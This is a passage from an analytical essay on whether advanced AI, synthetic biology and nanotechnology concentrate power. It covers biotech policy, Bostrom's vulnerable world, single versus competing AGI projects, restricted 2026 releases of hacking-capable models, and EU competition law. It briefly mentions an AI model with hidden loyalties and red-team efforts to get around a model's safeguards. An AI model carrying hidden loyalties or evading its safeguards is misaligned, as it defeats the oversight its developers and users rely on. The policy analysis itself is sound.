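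Governments can use genetic data to control people. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, were collecting DNA samples from residents aged 12 to 65, along with fingerprints and iris scans. In 2019 the American company Thermo Fisher said it would stop selling its human identification equipment in Xinjiang. This is probably the clearest route from biotechnology to coercive power, but DNA helps police identify people without replacing the police, so it strengthens a state that already has many people willing to help it.

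### A national race and a voluntary fund

In its April 2025 report, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, treated biotechnology as a contest between countries. It said that China had made the field a priority for 20 years and that the United States had about three years to act. It predicted a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and warned that the United States would never catch up if China reached it first. Its recommendations included at least $15 billion in federal spending over five years and a White House office to coordinate the work.

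The commission was right that the countries depend on each other. In a 2024 survey by the industry group BIO, 79% of the American biotechnology companies that responded had at least one contract with a Chinese-owned or China-based manufacturer, and they estimated that changing suppliers could take up to eight years. A government that cut off those services could delay new drugs. The prediction of a permanent lead is much more doubtful. Biological methods tend to spread through publications and trained people, as CRISPR did, and the commission did not identify a feedback loop as direct as AI improving AI. It was also asking Congress for money, so it had a reason to stress the danger of falling behind.

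While the commission worried about which large country would lead, the World Economic Forum's 2025 chapter "Losing control of biotech?" considered the countries with no chance of leading. It warned that a few dominant companies and countries could leave everyone else with limited access to the technology, and that poor countries would suffer most because they lacked awareness and expertise. Within countries, a small group might pay to become healthier and stronger while others could not afford to. The Forum noted that some cell therapies for cancer already cost half a million dollars or more per patient.

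Most of this is about unequal access, which can be very unjust without giving anyone the power to rule. The chapter's strongest example of direct control is a brain implant. A company or government that managed the implant and its online content might be able to read the user's thoughts, and removing the implant might be the user's only escape.

Countries rich in plants and animals have tried to get a share of the income companies earn from their genetic resources. Companies once had to collect a plant to study it, and the country it grew in could ask for payment. Now they can often download its genetic sequence instead. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity responded with the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025. Large companies that profit from genetic sequence data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into the fund, and at least half of the money should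 support indigenous peoples and local communities.

The agreement does not require companies to pay, although national governments could pass laws that do. The first contribution was $1,000, from a small company called TierraViva AI in November 2025. Even if every company paid, the fund would spread income without changing who makes decisions about research, prices and patents. The United States, home to many of the companies that would owe the most, is not a party to the convention.

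### The fear that too many people will have the tools

In the same chapter, the World Economic Forum gave much more space to the danger of biotechnology spreading. It argued that governments can detect nuclear programmes fairly easily by monitoring materials and equipment, but that biology has no comparable controls. Laboratories are relatively cheap, so the main barrier to misuse is expertise, and the Forum expected this barrier to weaken greatly within ten years.

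The Forum's survey respondents were less alarmed, ranking harm from frontier technologies last of 33 risks over two years and 23rd over ten. That category also includes quantum computing and geoengineering. The chapter also cites researchers who reported in 2022 that an AI system for drug discovery had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the molecules were chemicals, not organisms, and existed only on a computer. The Forum acknowledged that turning such a design into a weapon would require considerable further expertise.

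In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested how much AI helps with practical skill. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

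Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The numbers are also too small to rule out a substantial effect. By a rough calculation, AI could have cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. That estimate was also uncertain, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

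The trial is good evidence that AI had not turned beginners into competent biologists by mid-2025. Later models may help more, and the trial did not test how much AI helps people with years of training. Most participants in both groups failed, which suggests that practical skill was still scarce. That scarcity limits who can misuse biology, but it does not give anyone control of the field, because trained biologists work in thousands of separate laboratories.

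### The four steps compared

| Step | AI | Synthetic biology | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production gathers in few hands | Strongly for chips and computing power, less for models | Partly, among DNA suppliers and large drug companies | Unknown, because nobody has built it |
| The lead lasts | Leads have been short, but AI may speed up its own development | Patents last for years, while methods spread through research | Drexler expected machines that build machines to give a huge lead |
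| The lead becomes control | AI could replace some officials, soldiers and police | Companies could withhold medicines, and states could track people by their DNA | Assemblers could replace production workers, but other jobs would need AI |
| Existing checks fail | Uncertain | Courts and cheaper products have already limited some companies | Untested |

The biggest difference is in the third step. A company with a monopoly on an essential drug could demand a very high price or favourable laws, but it would still need people to run its factories, and a government that seized the patent would still need people to enforce its orders. AI can already do parts of a judge's or tax inspector's job, while nothing in synthetic biology can. Drexler also relied on AI for this part of his argument, because with assemblers alone his imaginary state would have had plenty of goods but still needed a great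 many officials.

Synthetic biology is more worrying than AI in that a disease can spread without its maker's help, whereas an AI model needs computers that somebody has to power. But this uncontrolled spread also makes a disease more useful for killing large numbers of people than for ruling them, because a ruler has to direct harm at opponents and spare supporters. A government might still use the threat of a disease to coerce others, particularly if it alone had a vaccine, but the disease could mutate or spread back to the government's own population.

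### Suleyman's dilemma

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now leads Microsoft's AI business, put AI and synthetic biology at the centre of *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. He argued that both technologies improve quickly, have many uses and let small groups cause huge damage. AI can also act with little supervision. Almost every useful technology in history has become cheaper and spread, and he expected these two to do the same.

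Suleyman thought this would spread power and concentrate it at the same time. Some companies would grow until they resembled states, and he pointed to Samsung's role in South Korea as an early example. Small groups would also be able to provide services and weapons that states provide now, as Hezbollah has in parts of Lebanon. National governments would lose authority to both.

He therefore argues that if societies leave the technologies open, somebody may eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, but if governments try to prevent that by watching every laboratory, computer and citizen, they may create a dictatorship more complete than any before it. In his view, giving up the technologies would not solve the problem either, because societies need new inventions to cope with ageing populations and a warming climate, and eventually collapse if they stop developing.

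The last part of the argument is the weakest. A country could give up one dangerous kind of research without giving up medicine or clean energy, just as most countries have given up biological weapons but kept vaccines. Inspectors can also check DNA orders without reading private correspondence, so the choice between catastrophe and dictatorship is less stark than it appears.

But Suleyman was right that both fears can be justified at once. Destroying something usually takes far fewer people and resources than governing it, so a technology can give thousands of people the means to kill while leaving only a few able to rule. He also thought one danger could lead to the other, because after a deadly engineered pandemic, frightened voters might accept surveillance they would previously have refused, and the people running it would have little reason to stop when the emergency ended.

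## Whether restricting dangerous technology concentrates power

Governments and companies rarely face Suleyman's choice in its starkest form. They usually decide who may order one DNA sequence, buy one kind of chip or use one AI model, and the same dilemma arises on this smaller scale. Misuse is more likely when many people have a dangerous tool, but if only a few have it, hardly anyone else can check what they do with it.

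### Counting the holders

Suppose that N people or organisations hold a dangerous technology, and that each has a probability p of misusing it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance of at least one misuse is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five holders each have a 1% annual chance of misusing the technology. The total risk is about 4.9% a year. With a thousand holders at 0.01% each, it is about 9.5%, although each holder is a hundred times less likely to misuse the technology. Over ten years the totals rise to nearly 40% and 63%. When each holder's risk is small, the total is roughly that risk multiplied by the number of holders, so if a government lets 200 times as many people have the technology, each must be 200 times less likely to misuse it to keep the total risk the same.

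This result favours narrow access, but the formula leaves out defence. Many of the thousand holders may use the technology to protect themselves and others. If their work halves the chance that an attack succeeds, the effective p falls to 0.005% and the total risk to about 4.9%, the same as with five holders. Defence helps a lot in computer security, where software owners can find flaws using the same searches as attackers. It helps less in biology, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

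Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. If all five holders used the same system and failed only through a hidden flaw in it, the yearly chance of an incident would be 1% instead of 4.9%, but all five would fail at once.

The largest omission is abuse by a holder whom nobody can check. If one of a thousand holders commits a crime with the technology, the other 999 can use the same technology to resist, but nobody can resist a sole holder this way. Each holder's chance of abuse, p, may also depend on the number of holders, N, since people behave better when equals are watching. Cutting the number of holders from five to one lowers the risk only if the remaining holder's chance of abuse stays below 4.9%. Even then, one abuse by a sole holder could do far more lasting damage.

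### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. No government could have kept the method secret for long, because other scientists would have discovered it too.

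Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

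Bostrom thinks reducing the number of potential attackers would not help much. In the formula above, halving p roughly halves the risk, but he expects a reduction of only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose 2,000 people are willing to attack and a government stops half of them. This matters only if the required number is between 1,000 and 2,000. If one attacker is enough, the world is still doomed, and if it takes a million, the world was never in danger. Bostrom treats each tenfold step in destructive power as about equally likely. A factor of two is about 0.3 of such a step, so if the possible range is three to six steps, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in 5% to 10% of cases.

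He concludes that only two things would protect civilisation against most black balls. They are policing good enough to intercept nearly every attacker in advance, and an authority that can make states cooperate. He imagines the police relying on a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors and human officers check. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person a year, the whole world could be watched for less than 1% of world output. To make states cooperate, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

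Bostrom acknowledges that mass surveillance and world government would both concentrate power enormously. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He offers no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he argues against waiting for proof, since a surveillance system takes years to build and a "black ball", his term for a technology that would by default destroy civilization, might give only days of warning. He suggests that building the system in calm times and leaving it mostly unused might be less dangerous than rushing to build it in a crisis. On Pettit's account of domination, however, the people able to turn the system on would already dominate everyone else.

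In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time with guns, germs or computers. He also warns that extreme cases make bad law. The missing trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about a future invention, which could be the first of its kind. Hanson's second point matters more for policy, because a surveillance state would certainly do harm in order to prevent a black ball that may never appear.

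Bostrom also describes milder measures against particular dangers, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would own synthesis machines. These measures would not protect against every black ball, but they could be carried out without watching the whole population.

### One AI project or several

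Some people would apply the same reasoning to AI by putting all the most advanced development in a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at most tasks. Such a project could pool chips and would have only one set of model parameters to guard, and companies would no longer have to cut corners to beat each other.

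*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines these claims for the United States and its allies. It accepts that one project would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could slow down companies that stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

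The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous moment. But China might centralise its own development in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also struggle to stop. The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard and better government protection, but it would be a more valuable target.

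Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and it gives several reasons.

- No Western rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a model with hidden loyalties.
- The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI than under competition.
- One project would work more closely with the government than several could, if only because a president has limited time.

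A government could try to prevent these problems by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, because they would only be policy, which a very powerful project might ignore. Market competition is harder to ignore, because a company that ignores its rivals goes out of business. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. It is very uncertain about this, but thinks no one should be confident of the opposite.

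That guess relies partly on governments being able to regulate competing developers, which the United States has been slow to do. If they cannot, the alternative to a single project is an uncontrolled race, and the comparison becomes closer. Forethought has also focused much of its work on AI-enabled coups, so it may weigh that danger more heavily than others would. But neither objection refutes its central point that rivals are a check a project cannot remove by changing its own rules.

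Several governments could share a project and check one another. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this possibility, though the organisation says most of the work is unfinished and it has no current plans to pursue the work further. Shared control would make it harder for one president to misuse the project. It would also slow decisions, and countries outside the group would have no more say than under a national project.

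### Fear as a pretext and licences as a barrier

In August, Sam Altman returned to a warning he had given at Evian, that AI's risks could become a pretext for concentrating power. He told the podcaster David Senra that some people are so nervous about losing control of AI that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, took this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who wants governments to be able to block dangerous systems.

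Altman's warning applies even if everyone is honest about the danger, because people who sincerely want to protect the world may accept emergency powers that a less sincere successor inherits. Nine days after the interview, his own company, OpenAI, announced its limits on GPT-6 Astra, which shows how hard the warning is to follow.

Licensing raises a similar problem. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries tend to obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. The cost of a licence, like the cost of training a model, is fixed, so small developers pay more per customer. If complying cost $50 million a year, a developer with 100 million customers would pay 50 cents for each, while one with a million would pay $50. A law could exempt small developers, but they would lose the exemption as soon as their models became good enough to compete with the leaders.

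The history of airline regulation supports the fear that licensing protects existing companies. From 1938 to 1978, American airlines needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major carriers. Applicants had to show that the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. Drug regulation is a more encouraging precedent. Approval is extremely expensive, yet small companies still develop new drugs, often with money from larger ones, because the regulator judges drugs on safety and effectiveness, not on whether the market has room for them. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Whether that agency would have protected OpenAI from competition would have depended largely on whether it judged applicants by the safety of their models or by the market's need for another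 company.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society slowly, oppose limiting how many people can obtain powerful models. They argue that as knowledge spreads and training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly intrusive enforcement. If a limit failed, a society that had relied on it would be unprepared. A market with only a few models would also have single points of failure, since a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks arrive. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

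Open-weight models typically trail the leading closed models by only a few months, which supports doubts that restrictions can work for long. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Restrictions are therefore easier to justify for a flaw that programmers can repair in weeks than for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, even though the second sounds more frightening.

### Who received the hacking models of 2026

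In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them without human guidance. The partners were meant to repair their software before attackers obtained similar tools.

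OpenAI limited Astra for similar reasons. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to give the advanced functions to testers first and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

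Both companies relied mainly on their own tests. Outsiders did help test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. Even so, each company judges whether its own products are too dangerous to sell. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

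| Date in 2026 | Model or function | Who had access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and over 40 others | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | US government, then Anthropic |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | About 100 American organisations | US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again | US government, then Anthropic |
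| 1 September | Astra's full hacking functions | A small group of testers (planned) | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer safeguards | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers | Anthropic |

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's second group included companies in power, water and health care and that, according to the Financial Times, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. Like OpenAI, Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Secrecy may keep them from becoming targets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic favoured its customers or friends.

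Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had Mythos Preview from the start, while rivals outside the programme did not. Many defenders who used the ordinary models instead found that the safeguards blocked their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

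The Commerce Department's June order against foreign users, which applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, shows a different danger. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government apparently feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence of only a narrow weakness, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

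Critics besides Macron included the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, who warned against depending on a small number of providers, according to People Matters' *‘Don’t leave AI rulemaking to companies like mine’*. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reported that investors complained the freeze gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Its own choice of partners would not have met that standard either, since it did not name the partners in the second group and no law governed the decision.

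The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The 18-day episode suggests that Anthropic's control over the models was not unchecked, because the government could stop the company. But the government could do so only because one company ran the models on computers it controlled, whereas nobody could have switched off an open-weight model that users had already downloaded.

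The case also shows that N can mean either the number of users or the number of controllers. About 200 organisations could use Mythos Preview in June, but only Anthropic held the model's parameters and could cut the others off. The risk of misuse rises with the number of users, while the risk of unchecked power depends mostly on the number of controllers. Adding 150 users therefore increased the risk of misuse without reducing the risk of unchecked power. Anthropic's ties to the state also grew closer, as Forethought would have predicted. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* relayed a report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency.

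How much misuse the limits prevented is unknown, because nobody can observe what attackers would have done with a public release. There is better evidence that defenders benefited. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the programme's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first weeks, but that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need access to such tools.

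Even if each restriction gives only a year's advantage, a company that restricts every new model keeps the power to choose who gets the best one. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is still available only to vetted organisations. The starting price has fallen from $25 per million input tokens (small units of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2, so approval is now a bigger barrier than price.

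### Limits that do not pick a winner

Some designs restrict what people can do with a technology without reserving it for a select group. Anthropic moved toward such a design in August, when it let eligible business customers use Mythos 5 to scan code they had connected to its security service. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes this as wider access for defenders who had missed the first release. A company can repair its own software this way without access to the model's full abilities. The method works less well for open-source software, because an attacker can copy the public code and request a scan of it.

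Published rules also leave less room for favouritism than private invitations. Under Anthropic's October scheme, security teams can apply for the tier that suits their work, whereas the first partners joined by arrangement with the company. But rejected applicants still have to accept the company's judgment unless someone else can hear an appeal. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body would reduce the company's power to choose who takes part, as long as the biggest developers did not control its board.

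Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before a surveillance system can operate. The same rule could apply to a dangerous model. Suppose three bodies review each request, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive one and a 10% chance of refusing a proper one. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of abusive requests succeed, but 27% of proper ones fail. If two of the three are enough, both error rates are 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single reviewer. This benefit depends on the bodies being independent, because three bodies appointed by the same president may all approve the same abuse.

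DNA screening comes closest to a restriction that favours no one. Suppliers check the sequences a customer orders, and the customer can still buy anything harmless from several competing firms. No supplier has to decide who should have access to biotechnology as a whole, and no single supplier can shut a customer out of the market. Mandatory screening with common standards would also stop firms from winning business by checking less. The cost of screening could still drive out small suppliers, so a government that wanted to keep several in business might have to provide the screening software free.

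AI is harder to divide in this way, because repairing a program takes largely the same skill as breaking into it. A time limit would help where no such division is possible. A regulator could let defenders use a new model first and require the developer to offer it more widely after six months, unless the developer showed publicly why the danger remained. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep the technology restricted. It would also oblige the regulator to release a model that might still be dangerous, since the safeguards needed for a safe general release may not exist by then. Anthropic said in June that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos.

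## Remedies that spread capability and income

Published rules and time limits can make a restriction less severe, but somebody still decides who gets the best tools. Other remedies try to spread AI, or the money it earns, among more people. Most address the first two steps of the argument about concentrated power by helping newcomers enter the market or catch up with the leaders. Sharing income mainly addresses the third step, because wealth buys political influence more easily when a few people have nearly all of it.

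### Competition law

Ordinary competition law usually punishes a company only after an authority has shown that it abused its position, which can take a decade. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses go through to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let rival services work with their own and may not favour their own products. By October 2026 the European Commission had fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the Act, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. Together, the fines equal about two days of the three companies' combined profits, based on their 2025 accounts.

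In July 2026 the Commission issued two orders to Google that concern AI. The first covers Android, which about 60% of Europe's mobile users have. Google must give rival assistants the access that its own Gemini already has, including the microphone, the camera, the screen and the ability to operate other apps. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the order covers 11 features, most of them due by August 2027. For five of them, such as control of other apps, Google may require an outside body to certify the assistant. Any app can use the other six if its user consents. Google cannot cancel an assistant's certificate, but it approves the certifiers and can dismiss them, so it keeps some influence over which assistants get access.

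Under the second order, Google must give rival search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymised data on what people search for and click, for a fee based on Google's costs. The requirement starts in January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*. The data should help smaller companies improve their products without first attracting hundreds of millions of users.

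It is too early to know whether either order works. Google says they could weaken privacy and security (MacRumors, *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access*, 2026). This claim serves Google's interests, but an assistant that can read messages and press buttons in other apps would be an attractive target for criminals. The rules also have a drawback for users. Apple said it would launch its new phone software in the EU without its Siri AI assistant because regulators had rejected its proposals for safe access. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met European standards and asked for a blanket exemption.

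The European Commission may soon extend the DMA to cloud computing. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) takes the view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission found that high switching costs tie customers to both services, and that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider. The two services together have 55% of the European market, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that a final decision was due within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

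Amazon says that the European cloud market is already competitive, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growth. Max von Thun, who had criticised the Paris summit for giving large companies too much prominence, welcomed the move in Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* and accused the two companies of locking in customers and excluding competitors. Easier switching would help an AI developer that wanted to leave Azure, but it would not increase the number of data centres available.

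The DMA also mostly doesn't cover the companies that speakers at policy forums worry about. It applies only to the kinds of service on its list. ICLE, a research centre generally sceptical of technology regulation, points out that a company that sells only AI may therefore fall outside it, however large the company becomes. ChatGPT or Claude might qualify as a "virtual assistant", a category written for products such as Alexa and Siri. The law firm Hausfeld explains in *Regulating artificial intelligence* that this could depend on whether a virtual assistant must provide access to other services or control physical devices. The argument for including chatbots gets stronger as they start to book taxis and send emails.

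The Commission's first review of the Act, in April 2026, left the list unchanged, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that some respondents to the Commission's consultation on AI wanted firm use of the existing rules, some wanted new ones, and others thought competition in AI was already strong enough. The Commission has not chosen among these approaches. It is also using ordinary competition law to investigate Google's use of publishers' content for AI and Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp.

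In the United Kingdom, the threat of regulation was enough to make Amazon and Microsoft change some of their practices. They cut the fees they charge customers for moving data elsewhere and made their cloud services work better with those of other providers, according to Slaughter and May, and the Competition and Markets Authority did not open the cloud investigations many had expected.

The same authority achieved much less on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. In 2024 and 2025 it examined Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, and blocked none of them. It decided that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it, so there was no merger to review. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff reported in January 2025 that investors in three of the same partnerships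 had received consultation rights and some exclusivity, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the money on the investors' cloud services. They warned that such terms could harm competition but proposed no action. Because merger review depends on a change of control, a developer can become dependent on a supplier through contracts that never trigger one.

### Whether weakening the leaders would slow progress

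No authority has broken up an AI company. An American court found in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. A year later the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI was already bringing new competition, but he ordered it to share some search data and banned exclusive deals for its search and AI products.

Opponents of a break-up argue that it would waste money and help China. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on training a model, four successors sharing that budget could spend only $2.5 billion each, and might all pay for the same experiments. A Chinese company that spent $5 billion would go from having half the leader's budget to having twice that of each successor.

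This is a serious objection to splitting up a laboratory, but it hardly applies to opening Android or making it easier to leave a cloud provider, because neither reduces anyone's training budget. A data-sharing rule could help a foreign rival, but Google may assess each applicant for security risks before it hands over search data.

The history of AT&T also suggests that making a dominant company share its technology can speed up progress. In 1956 the American government made AT&T license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in a 2020 study that later inventions building on those patents rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. They found no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Access to AT&T's inventions therefore helped little in a market newcomers could not enter, which is a reason to pair data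 sharing with access to customers.

### Public computing and public-interest AI

Governments and charities can also provide computing power, data and models directly. This lowers the cost of entry and helps with the fourth step by letting academics and regulators test AI independently.

Current AI, a non-profit launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, is the best-known attempt to spread AI capability that has come out of a policy forum. Its launch statement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), announced $400 million from the French government, charities and companies including Google. The non-profit aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years and provide a free "public option" for AI, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*.

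By mid-2026 Current AI had awarded its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Ten organisations had built an open-source chatbot, Alpha Chat, for it in seven weeks. It had also worked with an Indian government agency to develop a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. These projects serve people whom large companies have little commercial reason to serve, and Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, rejects scale as the measure of success. But the projects put no pressure on the leading developers, one of which helps fund Current AI.

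People who attended the Paris summit liked the emphasis on public AI but saw little to stop power from centralising further, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. The review also notes that Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French data centres and AI projects just before the meeting. Current AI's $400 million is less than half a percent of that. American charities work on a similar scale, as Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows.

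Several governments have bought or subsidised far more computing power. The table sets four public programmes against Colossus, a data centre in Memphis where Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 AI chips by early 2025. The last column shows how long an invented training run would take if it needed 100,000 chips for three months, or 300,000 chip-months:

time = 300,000 ÷ number of chips

| Facility | AI chips | Share of Colossus | Time for the run |
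|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | About 5,400 | 3% | 4.6 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 12% | 12.5 months |
| IndiaAI Mission, late 2025 | About 38,000 | 19% | 8 months |
| One planned EU "gigafactory" | About 100,000 | 50% | 3 months |
| Colossus, early 2025 | About 200,000 | 100% | 6 weeks |

These times are optimistic for the public programmes because the calculation assumes that all chips are equally fast and that every other user stops work. India's chips are of several types and are spread across data centres, and public programmes are meant to serve many users. The UK, German and Indian programmes together have about 67,000 chips, less than 2% of Google's capacity by Epoch AI's count.

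If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the building and network, Current AI's entire $400 million would buy about 10,000 chips. That is 5% of the number in Colossus, and it would leave nothing for electricity or staff. Current AI's first grants would buy 80 chips.

The United States has focused on access for researchers. The pilot of its National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024, gives academics computing time and models contributed by government agencies and companies. An official task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a full version. India has expanded access quickly by subsidising the rental of chips, but private companies still own them.

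Public computing at this scale can support specialised models and independent tests, but it cannot match the largest developers. A government could come closer by concentrating its chips on one project, but it would have to turn away most of the researchers it set out to help.

### Open-weight release

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If European hospitals had used one in June 2026, the American order against Anthropic's newest models would not have affected them.

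Governments mostly encourage open-weight release rather than require it. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 favoured open models, and the EU's AI Act excuses their developers from some paperwork unless the models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Companies, led by Chinese developers, have supplied most of the open models, and the best of these trail the best closed models by only a few months. These releases have had a much bigger practical effect than any public programme. Their main drawback is that people who want to misuse a model can download it too.

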